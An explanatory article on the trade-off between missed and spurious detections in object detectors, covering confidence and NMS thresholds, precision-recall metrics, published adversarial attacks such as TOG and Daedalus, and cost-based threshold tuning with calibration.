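# Missed and spurious detections in object detection: the trade-off and its tuning under adversarial attack

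## How a detector makes two kinds of error, and how thresholds balance them

Object detection is the part of computer vision that finds and names objects in images. A detector takes a photograph or video frame and returns a list of rectangles, each with a class label such as "pedestrian" or "car". Engineers build detectors to find road users for self-driving cars, polyps during colonoscopies and apples on orchard trees. In all of these uses, a detector can fail to report an object that is there (a missed detection, or false negative) or report one that is not there (a spurious detection, or false positive). Almost every detector has an adjustable minimum score for its reports, and changing it to reduce one kind of error tends to increase the other. Choosing a good setting is difficult on ordinary images and harder when an attacker alters the scene to make the detector err.

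### From an image to a list of boxes

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022), a paper on defending detectors, describes each box a detector produces with six values: four coordinates that fix its edges, a class label, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The detector takes an image and a confidence threshold, and outputs only the boxes whose score is above the threshold.

*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) distinguishes two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN, which first propose regions that might hold an object and then classify them, from one-stage detectors such as the YOLO family, which detect objects directly on the image. Both types generate far more candidate boxes than there are objects. For example, YOLO26's raw output contains 8,400 candidates per image, each with a score for every class, according to the documentation from its publisher, Ultralytics.

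Much of this excess comes from training. Images contain far more non-objects than objects, so developers usually assign several candidates to each real object to reduce the imbalance. *Do We Still Need Non-Maximum Suppression?*, a 2023 paper on calibrating detector scores, notes that this rewards the network for putting several boxes on the same object. Two filters then remove most of the extra candidates.

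The confidence threshold, the simpler filter, discards every candidate that scores below a fixed value, which Ultralytics sets to 0.25 by default. *Deep Learning Techniques for Visual Counting* (2022) describes the score as the probability that a box contains an object, which would be accurate if, for example, about 80% of the boxes scored 0.8 were correct. Many detectors do not meet that standard. *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026) reports that, in general-purpose vision models that search an image for whatever a text prompt describes, the same object can score 0.78 under one prompt and 0.15 under another. With a threshold of 0.25, the object would be detected only under the first prompt. It is therefore safer to treat the score as a ranking of boxes from one model under one set-up.

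### Removing duplicates

The other filter, non-maximum suppression (NMS), removes boxes that appear to cover the same object, judging by how much they overlap. The standard measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. For example, if two boxes are each 100 by 100 pixels and one is shifted 20 pixels to the right of the other, they share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. With a shift of 40 pixels, it drops to 0.43.

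*FeatureNMS* (2020) describes the classical NMS procedure. The program sorts all boxes by score and accepts the highest. It then goes down the list, accepting each box only if its IoU with every box already accepted is below the NMS threshold, commonly 0.5, and discards the rest. In a face-finding exercise in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), 60 windows clustered around two faces score above the cut-off. NMS reduces them to two boxes, one exactly on a face's centre and the other within a couple of pixels of the other face's centre. Applying the score cut-off before or after NMS gives the same result, because only a higher-scoring box can cause a box to be discarded.

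Raising the NMS threshold lets more overlapping boxes survive, including more duplicates. Lowering it deletes more duplicates but also starts to delete boxes on real objects that stand close together. Suppose one person stands partly behind another. Box A, on the person in front, scores 0.9. Box B, on the person behind, scores 0.8 and overlaps A by 0.55. Box C, a duplicate on the person in front, scores 0.7 and overlaps A by 0.60 and B by much less. A threshold of 0.5 deletes both B and C, so the detector misses a person. A threshold of 0.65 keeps all three boxes, one of them spurious. A threshold of 0.57 correctly keeps B and deletes C, but if their overlaps with A were exchanged, no threshold would do both.

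Hosang, Benenson and Schiele (2015) measured this effect in *A convnet for non-maximum suppression*. They generated images of one or two handwritten digits, four fifths of them overlapping pairs, with artificial detector scores that stayed high even where one digit covered another. They measured recall averaged over precision levels from 0.5 to 1 (both terms are defined below). The best NMS threshold they found, 0.3, reached 60.2%. When they computed overlap from the digits' exact outlines instead of from boxes, NMS reached 90.0%. Most of the shortfall therefore came from using box overlap to identify duplicates, and no choice of threshold could fix it. A small network they trained to remove duplicates using only scores and box overlaps reached 86.0%.

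Crowds of real people cause the same problem. *Confluence* (2020) shows a photograph in which NMS keeps a badly placed box with a score of 96.4% and deletes the well-placed boxes around a woman, a boy and a girl.

Some newer detectors can work without NMS, but every design still has a confidence threshold. YOLO26 has an NMS-free mode that returns at most 300 boxes per image, and the Ultralytics documentation still prescribes confidence filtering in that mode. *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection* (2026) found that RT-DETR-L, which is designed to work without NMS, still needed careful threshold adjustment to limit duplicates and other false boxes.

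### Counting the errors

The word "threshold" is used both in producing a detector's output and in scoring it, which are separate steps. Scoring requires images in which people have drawn a box around each real object. The scoring rules in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2012 (VOC2012) Development Kit* (Everingham and Winn, 2012), written for a long-running competition, are still close to standard practice. A reported box is correct if it has the right class and its IoU with the real object's box exceeds 0.5. Only one box per object can be correct, so five boxes on one object count as one correct detection and four false ones.

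The evaluation code for COCO, a larger benchmark, sorts the boxes by score and matches each in turn to the unmatched object it overlaps most, provided the overlap is large enough (Dollár and Lin, 2015). A box with no match counts as spurious, and an object with no match counts as missed. A badly placed box can therefore count as two errors. If a detector draws a single box around a pedestrian and the IoU is 0.43, the result is one spurious detection and one missed pedestrian. A well-placed box with the wrong class has the same effect.

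With TP for correct boxes (true positives), FP for spurious ones and FN for missed objects, two ratios summarise the result:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. The miss rate is 1 minus recall.

A small example makes the trade-off concrete. An image holds ten objects. After NMS, nine of them have a correct box, with scores of 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.80, 0.71, 0.62, 0.48, 0.35 and 0.22. The tenth has none. Six false boxes score 0.66, 0.45, 0.40, 0.28, 0.15 and 0.12. The outcome then depends on where the operator sets the confidence threshold:

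| Confidence threshold | Found | Spurious | Missed | Precision | Recall | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Each row is an operating point, the pair of error rates that one choice of thresholds produces. Lowering the threshold can never reduce recall, because it only adds boxes, but precision can rise or fall. At a threshold of 0.65, the detector reports five correct boxes and one false one, a precision of 0.83. At 0.47, it reports two more correct boxes and no more false ones, so precision rises to 0.88 before falling again at lower thresholds. No threshold recovers the tenth object, because the detector produced no box for it.

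Unlike the other two thresholds, the IoU threshold for matching changes the error counts without changing the detector's output. If the boxes scored 0.80 and 0.62 have an IoU of only 0.6 with their objects, and the evaluator raises the matching requirement from 0.5 to 0.75, the count changes from 6 found, 1 spurious and 4 missed to 4 found, 3 spurious and 6 missed. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the detector still outputs the same seven boxes, so a car acting on them would behave the same way. Two published error rates are therefore comparable only if both use the same rule for matching boxes to objects.

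### Why there is no ordinary false-positive rate

People who evaluate medical tests or spam filters normally report the false-positive rate, which is the number of false alarms divided by the number of cases where the right answer was "no". Object detection has no natural count of such cases. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) gives the usual reason, which is that every image contains infinitely many boxes that a detector should not report. *Defect Detection in Photolithographic Patterns Using Deep Learning Models* (2025) advises against any metric that relies on true negatives.

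Restricting boxes to whole pixels makes the number of possible boxes finite, but still too large to give a useful false-positive rate. An image of 640 by 480 pixels contains about 24 billion distinct rectangles, so one spurious box gives a rate of roughly 4 in 100 billion, and six give 25 in 100 billion. Both rates look nearly perfect, and the same number of spurious boxes would give even lower rates in a higher-resolution image.

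Researchers therefore plot precision against recall, neither of which uses true negatives, as the confidence threshold varies. Average precision (AP) summarizes that curve as the precision averaged over recall levels. In the VOC2012 version, Everingham and Winn first replace the precision at each recall level with the highest precision reached at that level or any higher one, which smooths out the zigzags, and then take the area under the resulting curve. For the ten-object image, the smoothed precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.5, 0.875 up to 0.7, 0.727 up to 0.8, 0.692 up to 0.9, and 0 beyond that, which gives an AP of 0.82. COCO's main metric averages AP over all classes and over ten matching thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. An average of AP across classes is generally called mean average precision (mAP).

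AP doesn't require choosing a threshold, so it is convenient for comparing models but a rather poor guide to how a deployed detector performs at its chosen threshold. False boxes ranked below the last correct box also have no effect on AP. Deleting the false boxes scored 0.15 and 0.12 would not change it, and neither would adding fifty more with similar scores, even though a detector run at a threshold of 0.1 would output all of them.

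Work on pedestrian detection often uses another pair of measures, the miss rate and the number of false positives per image. In the example, the number of false positives per image is 1, 3 or 6, depending on the threshold. This measure has an advantage over precision when many images contain no objects. If nine such images are added to the test and the detector puts one spurious box in each at a threshold of 0.5, precision drops from 0.86 to 0.38 although the detector has not changed, while false positives per image stay at 1. The usual summary of the two measures, the log-average miss rate, shares a weakness with AP because it averages over many thresholds. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) argues that such averages give little weight to the range of thresholds that matters for safety.

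### Choosing an operating point

The conventional way to choose a threshold, as *Automated Dislocation Detection in Electron Channelling Contrast Imaging* (2026) describes it for YOLO models, is to try many on a validation set (labelled images held back from training) and take the one with the highest F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), so it gives a missed object (FN) and a spurious box (FP) the same weight.

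That equal weight can give nearly the same F1 to two thresholds that most users would not consider interchangeable. In the ten-object example, a threshold of 0.47 gives 7 found, 1 spurious and 3 missed, for an F1 of 0.778. A threshold of 0.2 gives 9 found, 4 spurious and 1 missed, for an F1 of 0.783. Under the convention, 0.2 would be chosen because its F1 is half a percentage point higher.

*TRUE-Colon* (2026), a comparison of polyp detectors, shows how much the choice of threshold can change both kinds of error. At a threshold of 0.2, the RT-DETR model had a precision of 0.398 and a recall of 0.720. At a threshold chosen for that model, precision was 0.577 and recall was 0.651. Spurious boxes fell from about 1.5 to about 0.7 per correct box, while recall fell by about seven percentage points.

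In the apple comparison, at a very low threshold of 0.05, YOLO11n found 1,465 apples and missed 46, but it also reported 920 spurious boxes, giving a recall of 0.97 and a precision of 0.61. YOLO11n had the highest mAP of the detectors in that study, but its F1 at this threshold was lower than YOLOv10n's. A grower who wants to count fruit would therefore choose the wrong model by ranking them on mAP.

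A good threshold for one detector does not carry over to another. The pedestrian study computed an upper bound on the confidence threshold for each detector it tested, and the bound varied greatly even between training runs that shared the same feature extractor. In the dislocation study, which looked for crystal defects in electron-microscope images, F1 barely changed between thresholds of about 0.05 and 0.7. The researchers chose 0.025, a tenth of the usual default, because their detector gave low scores to many real defects and produced few convincing false detections. They expect other data to behave differently.

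Developers tune the threshold on images they already have, then use it on images they have not seen. *TRUE-Colon* warns against tuning it on the test images, which makes the results look better than they should and is impossible in a clinic, which must set the threshold beforehand. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews work by Oksuz and colleagues, who argue that a deployed detector must be judged at its operating threshold. When they tested a detector on driving images from a different collection, using thresholds tuned on the original one, its errors were mostly misses. The review adds that thresholds tuned this way do not guarantee a particular miss rate once conditions change.

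### Turning a map of scores into ones and zeros

Some systems, including several defences, also apply a threshold before producing any boxes. They score each location in the image by how likely it is to contain an object, then binarise the resulting map by setting scores at or above a cut-off to 1 and the rest to 0. Later steps group neighbouring 1s into clusters and treat each cluster as a possible object.

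In an example map of four by four cells, a clearly visible object fills the four cells at the top left, a faint one occupies the two lowest cells of the right-hand column, and the bottom-left cell contains only misleading background.

| Row | Scores | Cut at 0.5 | Cut at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 0.7 0.1 0.0 | 1 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 0.6 0.2 0.1 | 1 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 0.2 0.1 0.4 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 |
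| 4 | 0.3 0.0 0.1 0.4 | 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 1 |

The higher threshold detects the clear object but misses the faint one. Lowering it recovers the faint object but also adds a spurious cell. A threshold of 0.35 would keep the faint object and exclude the spurious cell here, but only because the background happens to score lower than the faint object.

Systems that combine several thresholds face the same trade-off. *An automatic counting algorithm for the quantification and uncertainty analysis* (2026) describes a program that counts microglia, a type of brain cell, by applying three thresholds to a filtered image. The paper reports a random search through combinations of the three, which recorded the combination with the fewest false alarms for each number of cells found. Even among these combinations, those that found more of the cells also produced more false alarms.

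Binarising also discards information that a confidence threshold keeps. A box that passes the confidence threshold keeps its score, so a later step can tell a 0.95 from a 0.51. In the binary map, cells scored 0.9 and 0.51 both become 1, while a cell scored 0.49 becomes 0. A small change in a score near the cut-off can therefore add or remove a whole cell, which matters for defences such as DetectorGuard that binarise this kind of map.

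## How attacks raise missed and spurious detections

Missed and spurious detections occur on ordinary images, but an attacker can also cause them deliberately by changing an image in ways that leave the scene looking much the same to a person. The operator's thresholds normally remain unchanged during an attack. Whether different thresholds would have helped depends on how the attack changed the scores of real objects relative to the scores of everything else.

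### What attackers change, and what they want

Attackers change images in two main ways. They can alter almost every pixel slightly, which is hard to see but normally requires access to the image between the camera and the detector. Or they can use an adversarial patch, a limited region of the image whose content they control completely. A patch is easier to notice, but an attacker can print it and stick it on a road sign or a shirt. To make a patch work in front of a real camera, attackers optimise it over many simulated lighting conditions and viewing angles, and favour colours that a printer can reproduce (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*).

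The position of a patch affects how it can disrupt detection. A patch over an object covers part of it, so it could cause a miss even with a meaningless pattern. *ARMOR* (2026), which tests defences on aerial video of cars, therefore includes a patch with random content as a control. A patch near an object leaves it fully visible but changes the surroundings that the detector also uses. A patch far from the object can affect its detection only if the detector lets distant parts of the image influence the object's score, and detectors differ in this respect. Nguyen and colleagues cite a finding that two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN are harder to attack than one-stage detectors, partly because the features in two-stage detectors draw on a smaller area of the image.

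An attacker usually has one of three aims. A hiding attack, also called a vanishing attack, is meant to make the detector miss an object. A fabrication attack is meant to make it report objects that are not there. A mislabelling attack changes the object's predicted class but leaves the box in place. Some attackers accept any wrong output.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the detector. An attacker who has the network's weights can calculate how each pixel affects each score. Without the weights, an attacker must usually either build the attack against a different detector and hope it also works on the target, or query the target repeatedly and adjust the image based on its outputs.

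### How TOG pushes scores down or up

*TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced a family of attacks, called "targeted adversarial objectness gradient", that covers all three aims. During training, a program compares the detector's output with the correct labels, computes a loss (a number that grows as the two diverge), and adjusts the network's weights to reduce it. TOG reverses this process by keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the image.

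The loss of a detector such as YOLOv3 has separate parts for whether a candidate box contains an object, where the box lies, and which class it has. The first part depends on the objectness score C, the network's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely the box is to contain an object. When the correct answer is "no object", the candidate adds −ln(1 − C) to the loss. A candidate with an objectness of 0.9 adds 2.30, while one with 0.1 adds only 0.11.

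To hide objects, the attacker computes the objectness loss as if the image were empty, so that every candidate should have been background:

L = −Σ ln(1 − C)

The gradient of L shows, for each pixel, whether a slightly higher value would raise or lower the loss. The attack then moves every pixel a small step α in the direction that lowers it. Fabrication uses the same loss and moves every pixel the other way:

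hiding: x ← x − α · sign(∇L)

fabrication: x ← x + α · sign(∇L)

Lowering L pushes the objectness scores towards 0, and raising it pushes them towards 1. After each step, the program limits the total change to any pixel. *TOG* used ten steps of 0.008 and a limit of 0.031, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). That limit is about 8 of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. The loss shown here comes from a second paper by the same group, *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020). *TOG* used the detector's full loss.

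Objectness is an effective target because YOLOv3 multiplies it by the class probability to get the confidence score. A car with an objectness of 0.9 and a class probability of 0.95 scores 0.86. If an attack cuts its objectness to 0.05, the score drops to about 0.05, even though the class probability is unchanged.

In the second paper, Chow and colleagues attacked six detectors and measured mean average precision (mAP) on the full test sets. These are four of the six, with the mislabelling attack aimed at the most likely wrong class:

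| Detector and test images | mAP, no attack (%) | Hiding | Fabrication | Mislabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (Darknet53), VOC | 83.43 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 3.15 |
| SSD512, VOC | 79.83 | 6.23 | 0.50 | 2.53 |
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 67.37 | 0.14 | 1.24 | 2.14 |
| YOLOv3 (Darknet53), COCO | 54.16 | 0.41 | 1.46 | 5.43 |

Hiding, fabrication and mislabelling attacks all bring mAP close to zero, so mAP alone does not show whether a detector has stopped reporting objects or is reporting them everywhere. The number of boxes does show this. In tests of three of the detectors at different confidence thresholds, hiding sharply reduced the number of boxes at every threshold. Fabrication greatly increased it, and mislabelling left it almost unchanged.

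These results assume that the attacker has the weights of the detector under attack. When attacks were instead built against one detector and used on another, their effect varied widely. Images altered to cause any kind of error in Faster R-CNN lowered the mAP of SSD300 only from 76.1% to 75.8%, but images similarly altered against SSD512 lowered that of Faster R-CNN from 67.4% to 36.0%. The kind of error can also change when an attack is used on a different detector. In one example, a mislabelling attack built against SSD300 made SSD512 report extra objects instead.

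### Why a wrong label counts as two errors

Under the usual scoring rules, mislabelling an object is at least as bad as hiding it, even though the detector still draws a box around it. If an attack changes the label on a pedestrian's box to "dog", it causes two errors. The pedestrian counts as missed because it no longer has a box of the right class, and the box counts as spurious because it matches no real dog.

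In the ten-object image from the previous section, a threshold of 0.5 gave six correct boxes, one spurious box and four missed objects. If an attack changes the labels on all the correct boxes but not their scores, the detector still reports seven boxes in the same places, but all seven are now spurious and all ten objects are missed. Adjusting the confidence threshold cannot correct this, because a lower threshold adds more mislabelled boxes and a higher one removes boxes without restoring any labels.

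Causing a specific wrong label is harder than causing any wrong label. When Chow and colleagues targeted the class the detector scored as least likely, it mislabeled nearly all objects but gave fewer than 80% the targeted label.

The practical harm of a wrong label depends on what the label is. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) describes patches that change the state a detector reports for a traffic light, including one that turns red arrows into green ones. On one dataset, the patches changed labels without creating extra objects. On two others, the detector missed some lights and reported objects on the patch itself. An attack meant to change labels can therefore also cause missed and spurious detections.

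### How Daedalus defeats non-maximum suppression

TOG's fabrication attack works mainly by raising scores. Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Daedalus*, also attacked the step that removes duplicates. YOLOv3 produces 10,647 candidate boxes per image, and normally the confidence threshold and non-maximum suppression (NMS) remove almost all of them. Daedalus changes the image so that large numbers of boxes pass both filters. It does this by minimising the following quantity, averaged over the boxes of the classes under attack, together with the visible change to the image:

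(confidence − 1)² + (box area / image area)²

The first term is smallest when the confidence is 1, which gets the box past the confidence threshold. The second is smallest when the box has almost no area, which gets it past NMS because small boxes rarely overlap. The two boxes in the previous section are each 100 by 100 pixels, with centres 20 pixels apart. Their intersection over union (IoU) is 0.67, so NMS at a threshold of 0.5 deletes one. If both shrink to 30 by 30 pixels around the same centres, the IoU drops to 0.2 and NMS keeps both. At 20 by 20 pixels, they do not overlap, so NMS keeps both at any threshold above zero.

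Directly minimising the overlap between every pair of boxes took about 40 minutes per image, compared with 22 for the simpler version, and succeeded less often when the attack had to be strong.

On YOLOv3, the reported false-positive rate is at least 90% at every NMS threshold from 0.5 to 0.95, and up to 99.9% for the stronger attacks. This rate is the number of false boxes divided by all reported boxes, or 1 minus precision, so it doesn't require counting the boxes that the detector rightly did not report. A rate of 90% means nine false boxes for every correct one. The averages come from small samples of ten images for each attack strength and 100 images for two of the strengths.

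The range of NMS thresholds also makes the result look more general than it is. Thresholds above 0.5 are more permissive than the common setting, and at 0.95 NMS would leave many duplicates even on an unattacked image. The result at 0.5 is better evidence that the attack works. The geometry of the boxes, rather than the reported range, is the reason to expect lower thresholds to fail too.

Daedalus creates misses as well as spurious boxes. A box that shrinks to a small part of a car no longer has an IoU above 0.5 with the car, so under the usual scoring rule the car counts as missed unless another box still fits it. This helps explain why mAP fell from 45–59% to 0–17.8%. A person might still guess from the cluster of small boxes that something is there, but a program that needs the car's size and position could not rely on the boxes.

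Other attacks add large numbers of false boxes while trying to keep the correct ones. Shapira and colleagues take this approach in *Phantom Sponges* because a detector that still finds the real objects arouses less suspicion. Their main aim is to slow the detector down by giving NMS more boxes to process. According to *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey of such attacks, slowing the detector conflicts with preserving the original detections. In its most aggressive setting, the Groundswell attack increased the candidates that reach NMS in a small YOLOv5 model from 101 to about 19,000, but only 18% of the original detections survived. A more cautious setting produced 13,000 candidates and kept 64% of the original detections.

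### What later tests found on newer detectors

TOG and Daedalus date from 2019 and 2020, and their headline results come from tests on detectors that most developers have since replaced. Later tests found weaker effects, though the results were mixed.

Nguyen and colleagues rewrote TOG for a different software framework and ran it on newer versions of two of the original detector types. With ten steps and a slightly larger pixel limit, the hiding attack lowered mAP from 58.1% to 40.2% on Faster R-CNN and from 52.8% to 32.1% on YOLOv3. Chow and colleagues had reported mAP below 1% for both. Nguyen and colleagues warn that their version may differ from the original, and the detectors' weights also differ. The retest confirms that the attack works but casts doubt on whether its near-total effect is general. The fabrication attack lowered YOLOv3's mAP less, to 38.3%, but it may have added more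 spurious boxes than that drop suggests, because false boxes that rank below the correct ones have little or no effect on mAP.

The same researchers tested newer designs with a different attack, EBAD, which aims to make detectors mislabel objects. With full access to the detector, EBAD lowered mAP by 43% on a small YOLOv3 model, but by only 8% on DETR, a transformer-based detector that works without NMS, and by 15% on GLIP, which also learns from text. When they built the attack against older detectors and transferred it to recent ones, including GLIP and Grounding DINO, mAP fell by less than 10%. They suggest that new architectures and larger training sets may explain this. They did not run TOG on these detectors.

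Newer detectors are not consistently safer, however. *ComplicitSplat* (2025) describes an attack that disguises objects in three-dimensional digital scenes as something else. When it made a stop sign resemble a soccer ball, the attack succeeded in 20% of views with YOLOv3 and 52% with YOLOv11. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) reports that images altered to mislead the largest YOLOv8 model also misled Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and detectors based on the Swin Transformer. These attacks differ from TOG and from each other, so the percentages cannot be used to rank the detectors, but the results show that a detector's resistance to one attack is poor evidence of its resistance to another.

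*Latency NMS Attacks*, by Monteuuis and colleagues, retested Daedalus more directly and concluded that attacks that overload NMS have very limited negative effects in realistic deployments. According to the 2026 survey, the team tested Daedalus and three later attacks on 15 YOLO models. The attacks did not transfer between YOLO versions or even between sizes of the same version, so an attacker would need to know the exact model. Each of three defences also removed the attacks' effect on the number of reported boxes.

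That conclusion concerns speed more than accuracy. In the same test, with the default limit of 300 reported boxes per image, the attacks still raised the average count from 6 to between 152 and 300. Even if all six original boxes were correct and were still reported, precision would be no higher than about 4%. Reducing the limit to 10 brought the count down to between 6 and 8, but this does not ensure that the correct boxes remain, because the limit removes real boxes first if false ones outrank them.

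If a detector doesn't use NMS, an attacker no longer needs to shrink boxes but can still raise their scores. *TrackFlood* (2026) attacks YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR, all of which can run without NMS. Extra boxes above the confidence threshold do not slow these detectors, but they still appear in the output and reach any program that uses it. RT-DETR can return at most 300 boxes, but most scenes contain far fewer objects. Another defense is to train detectors to resist attacks that add many boxes, as *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) does.

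### When changing the threshold helps

If an attack changes the scores but preserves their order, the precision-recall curve stays the same and the detector moves to a different operating point on it. If the attack changes the ranking of the boxes, or adds or removes boxes, the curve itself moves, and the old combination of precision and recall may no longer be available at any threshold. These two effects look alike to an operator who sees only the output at one threshold.

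In the ten-object image, the nine correct boxes score between 0.22 and 0.95, and the six false boxes between 0.12 and 0.66. Suppose an attack halves all fifteen scores. A threshold of 0.5 now returns no boxes, but the ranking is unchanged, so average precision (AP) is still 0.82. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 returns the same seven boxes that 0.5 returned before the attack.

If the attack halves only the scores of the nine true boxes, the highest becomes 0.475, below the false box at 0.66. The table compares this attack with one that leaves the original boxes unchanged and adds ten false boxes at 0.97.

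| Attack | Threshold | Found | Spurious | Missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| None | 0.3 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| True scores halved | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| True scores halved | 0.3 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Ten false boxes at 0.97 | 0.5 | 6 | 11 | 4 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Ten false boxes at 0.97 | 0.3 | 8 | 13 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.80 |

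After the attack halves the scores of the correct boxes, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 restores recall to 0.60. But precision is 0.67, down from 0.86 before the attack, because the detector now reports three false boxes alongside the six correct ones. No other threshold raises precision above 0.67. The attack has worsened the precision-recall curve, reducing AP from 0.82 to 0.59, and changing the threshold only selects a different point on that curve, so it recovers only part of the loss.

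Example images from *ARMOR* show something similar. Under an attack tailored to each defence, several defended detectors still produced boxes for cars, but the scores were below the usual threshold of 0.50, so the detectors reported none. A lower threshold would have returned those boxes, but whether it would be worth using depends on how many false boxes had similar scores. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) found that the success of physical attacks also rose with the confidence threshold on all six detectors it tested.

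Under a stronger hiding attack, even this partial remedy fails for most purposes, because a threshold low enough to recover the objects also lets through too many spurious boxes. Suppose the nine true scores all fall to 0.01. A threshold of 0.005 would recover them, along with the six false boxes in the example. But the example lists only false boxes with noticeable scores, and a real detector has thousands of other candidates near zero. YOLO26 starts with 8,400 candidates per image. If 1% of them were background boxes that scored above 0.005 and reached the output, they would add 84 spurious boxes, and precision would be 0.09.

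TOG's results suggest that it usually does this more serious kind of damage. AP depends on the order of the scores, not their size, so an attack that only scaled every score down would leave mAP unchanged. In the original tests, hiding reduced mAP to below 7% on all six detectors. However, evaluators often discard boxes below some very low score before computing mAP. An attack that pushed true boxes below that cut-off would reduce mAP even if it preserved their order, but a threshold that low would be of little use in practice.

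In the fabrication case, the ten false boxes score 0.97 and the best true box scores 0.95, so every threshold that keeps a true box also keeps all ten false ones. Precision is at most 0.39 at any threshold that still finds an object, and AP falls to 0.35. Limiting the output to the ten highest-scoring boxes would leave only false ones. Raising the threshold to 0.97 removes the false boxes but also removes every correct detection in the image.

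## The view that the confidence threshold should follow the cost of each error

An operator can change a detector's confidence threshold without seeing the network's weights, retraining it or adding computation, and can easily reverse the change. The threshold can also differ by class and place. A city could use one detector everywhere, with a low threshold for pedestrians near a school and a higher one for parked cars.

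The main argument for tuning the threshold is that missed and spurious detections rarely do equal harm. A car that brakes for a spurious box loses a little time, while a car that fails to detect a pedestrian may hit them. If the operator can say how many spurious boxes would be as bad as one miss, a short calculation gives the threshold.

### Deriving the threshold from the costs

Suppose a box has a probability p of being correct. Keeping it costs (1 − p) × C_spurious on average, because 1 − p is the chance that it is spurious. Dropping it costs p × C_miss on average, because p is the chance that it was the box on a real object. Keeping the box is cheaper when

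(1 − p) × C_spurious < p × C_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_spurious / (C_spurious + C_miss)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a miss is nine times as costly as a spurious box, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1. If the costs are equal, it is 0.5. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* credits the rule to a 2001 paper by Charles Elkan on cost-sensitive learning.

The rule also works in reverse, so every threshold implies a cost ratio, even if the operator never considered one. If the scores are accurate probabilities, the Ultralytics default of 0.25 suits someone who considers a miss three times as bad as a spurious box. The weather study calculated that, on its driving images, choosing the threshold with the best F1 amounted to treating a miss as about 1.8 times as bad as a spurious box. For F2, a variant of F1 that favours recall, the ratio was about 6.2.

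The table gives the total cost for the ten-object image from the earlier sections when a spurious box costs 1 and a miss costs 9, first without an attack and then under the two attacks described above.

| Confidence threshold | No attack | True scores halved | Ten false boxes at 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15 | 15 | 25 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 39 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 37 | 91 | 47 |

The threshold of 0.1 has the lowest cost of the three in every column. Its cost does not rise under the hiding attack, because the confidence of the weakest true box falls from 0.22 to 0.11, which is still above the threshold. An operator who sets a low threshold because misses have a high cost therefore gets some protection against hiding attacks too. This fits the earlier finding that physical attacks succeed more often at higher thresholds.

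That protection has a limit. If the attack divided the true scores by ten instead of two, the highest would be 0.095, and at a threshold of 0.1 the detector would miss all ten objects and report six spurious boxes. The cost would be 96, more than the 90 for switching the detector off. Tuning also does not remove the fabricated boxes, which add 10 to the cost at all three thresholds.

Without an attack, a threshold of 0.2 does slightly better on this image than the rule's threshold. Its cost is 13, because it removes the false boxes at 0.15 and 0.12 and no true ones. But when an attack halves the true scores, its cost rises to 31, compared with 15 for a threshold of 0.1. Tuning the threshold closely to clean images can remove the margin that would have helped under attack.

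### Why the scores must be calibrated

The rule requires p, the true probability that a box is correct, but a detector outputs only a score. The score equals p only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that its scores are accurate probabilities.

A hiding attack breaks the agreement between a box's score and its chance of being correct. Suppose that 1,000 boxes on clean images score about 0.08, and 80 of them are correct. If a miss costs 9 and a spurious box costs 1, dropping all the boxes costs 720 and keeping them costs 920, so a threshold of 0.1 rightly drops them. Now suppose an attack pushes another 400 correct boxes down to the same score, which raises the share of correct boxes to 34%. Dropping them all now costs 4,320, while keeping them still costs 920. The threshold of 0.1 still drops them because their scores are about 0.08, but this is now the wrong decision.

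Detectors are often poorly calibrated even without an attack. The usual measure, detection expected calibration error (D-ECE), sorts boxes into bins by score and averages the gap between mean score and precision across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of boxes. In *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (2023), Oksuz, Joy and Dokania object that D-ECE ignores how well the boxes fit. They call a detector calibrated if its confidence equals the precision multiplied by the average IoU of the correct boxes. If 80% of the boxes at some score are correct and their average IoU is 0.75, that score should be 0.6.

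This stricter definition gives more information about each box, but the cost rule needs scores that match precision. A group of boxes with a 12% chance of being correct and an average IoU of 0.75 would score 0.09. At a cost ratio of nine to one, the threshold is 0.1, so these boxes would be dropped even though their 12% chance of being correct makes them worth keeping.

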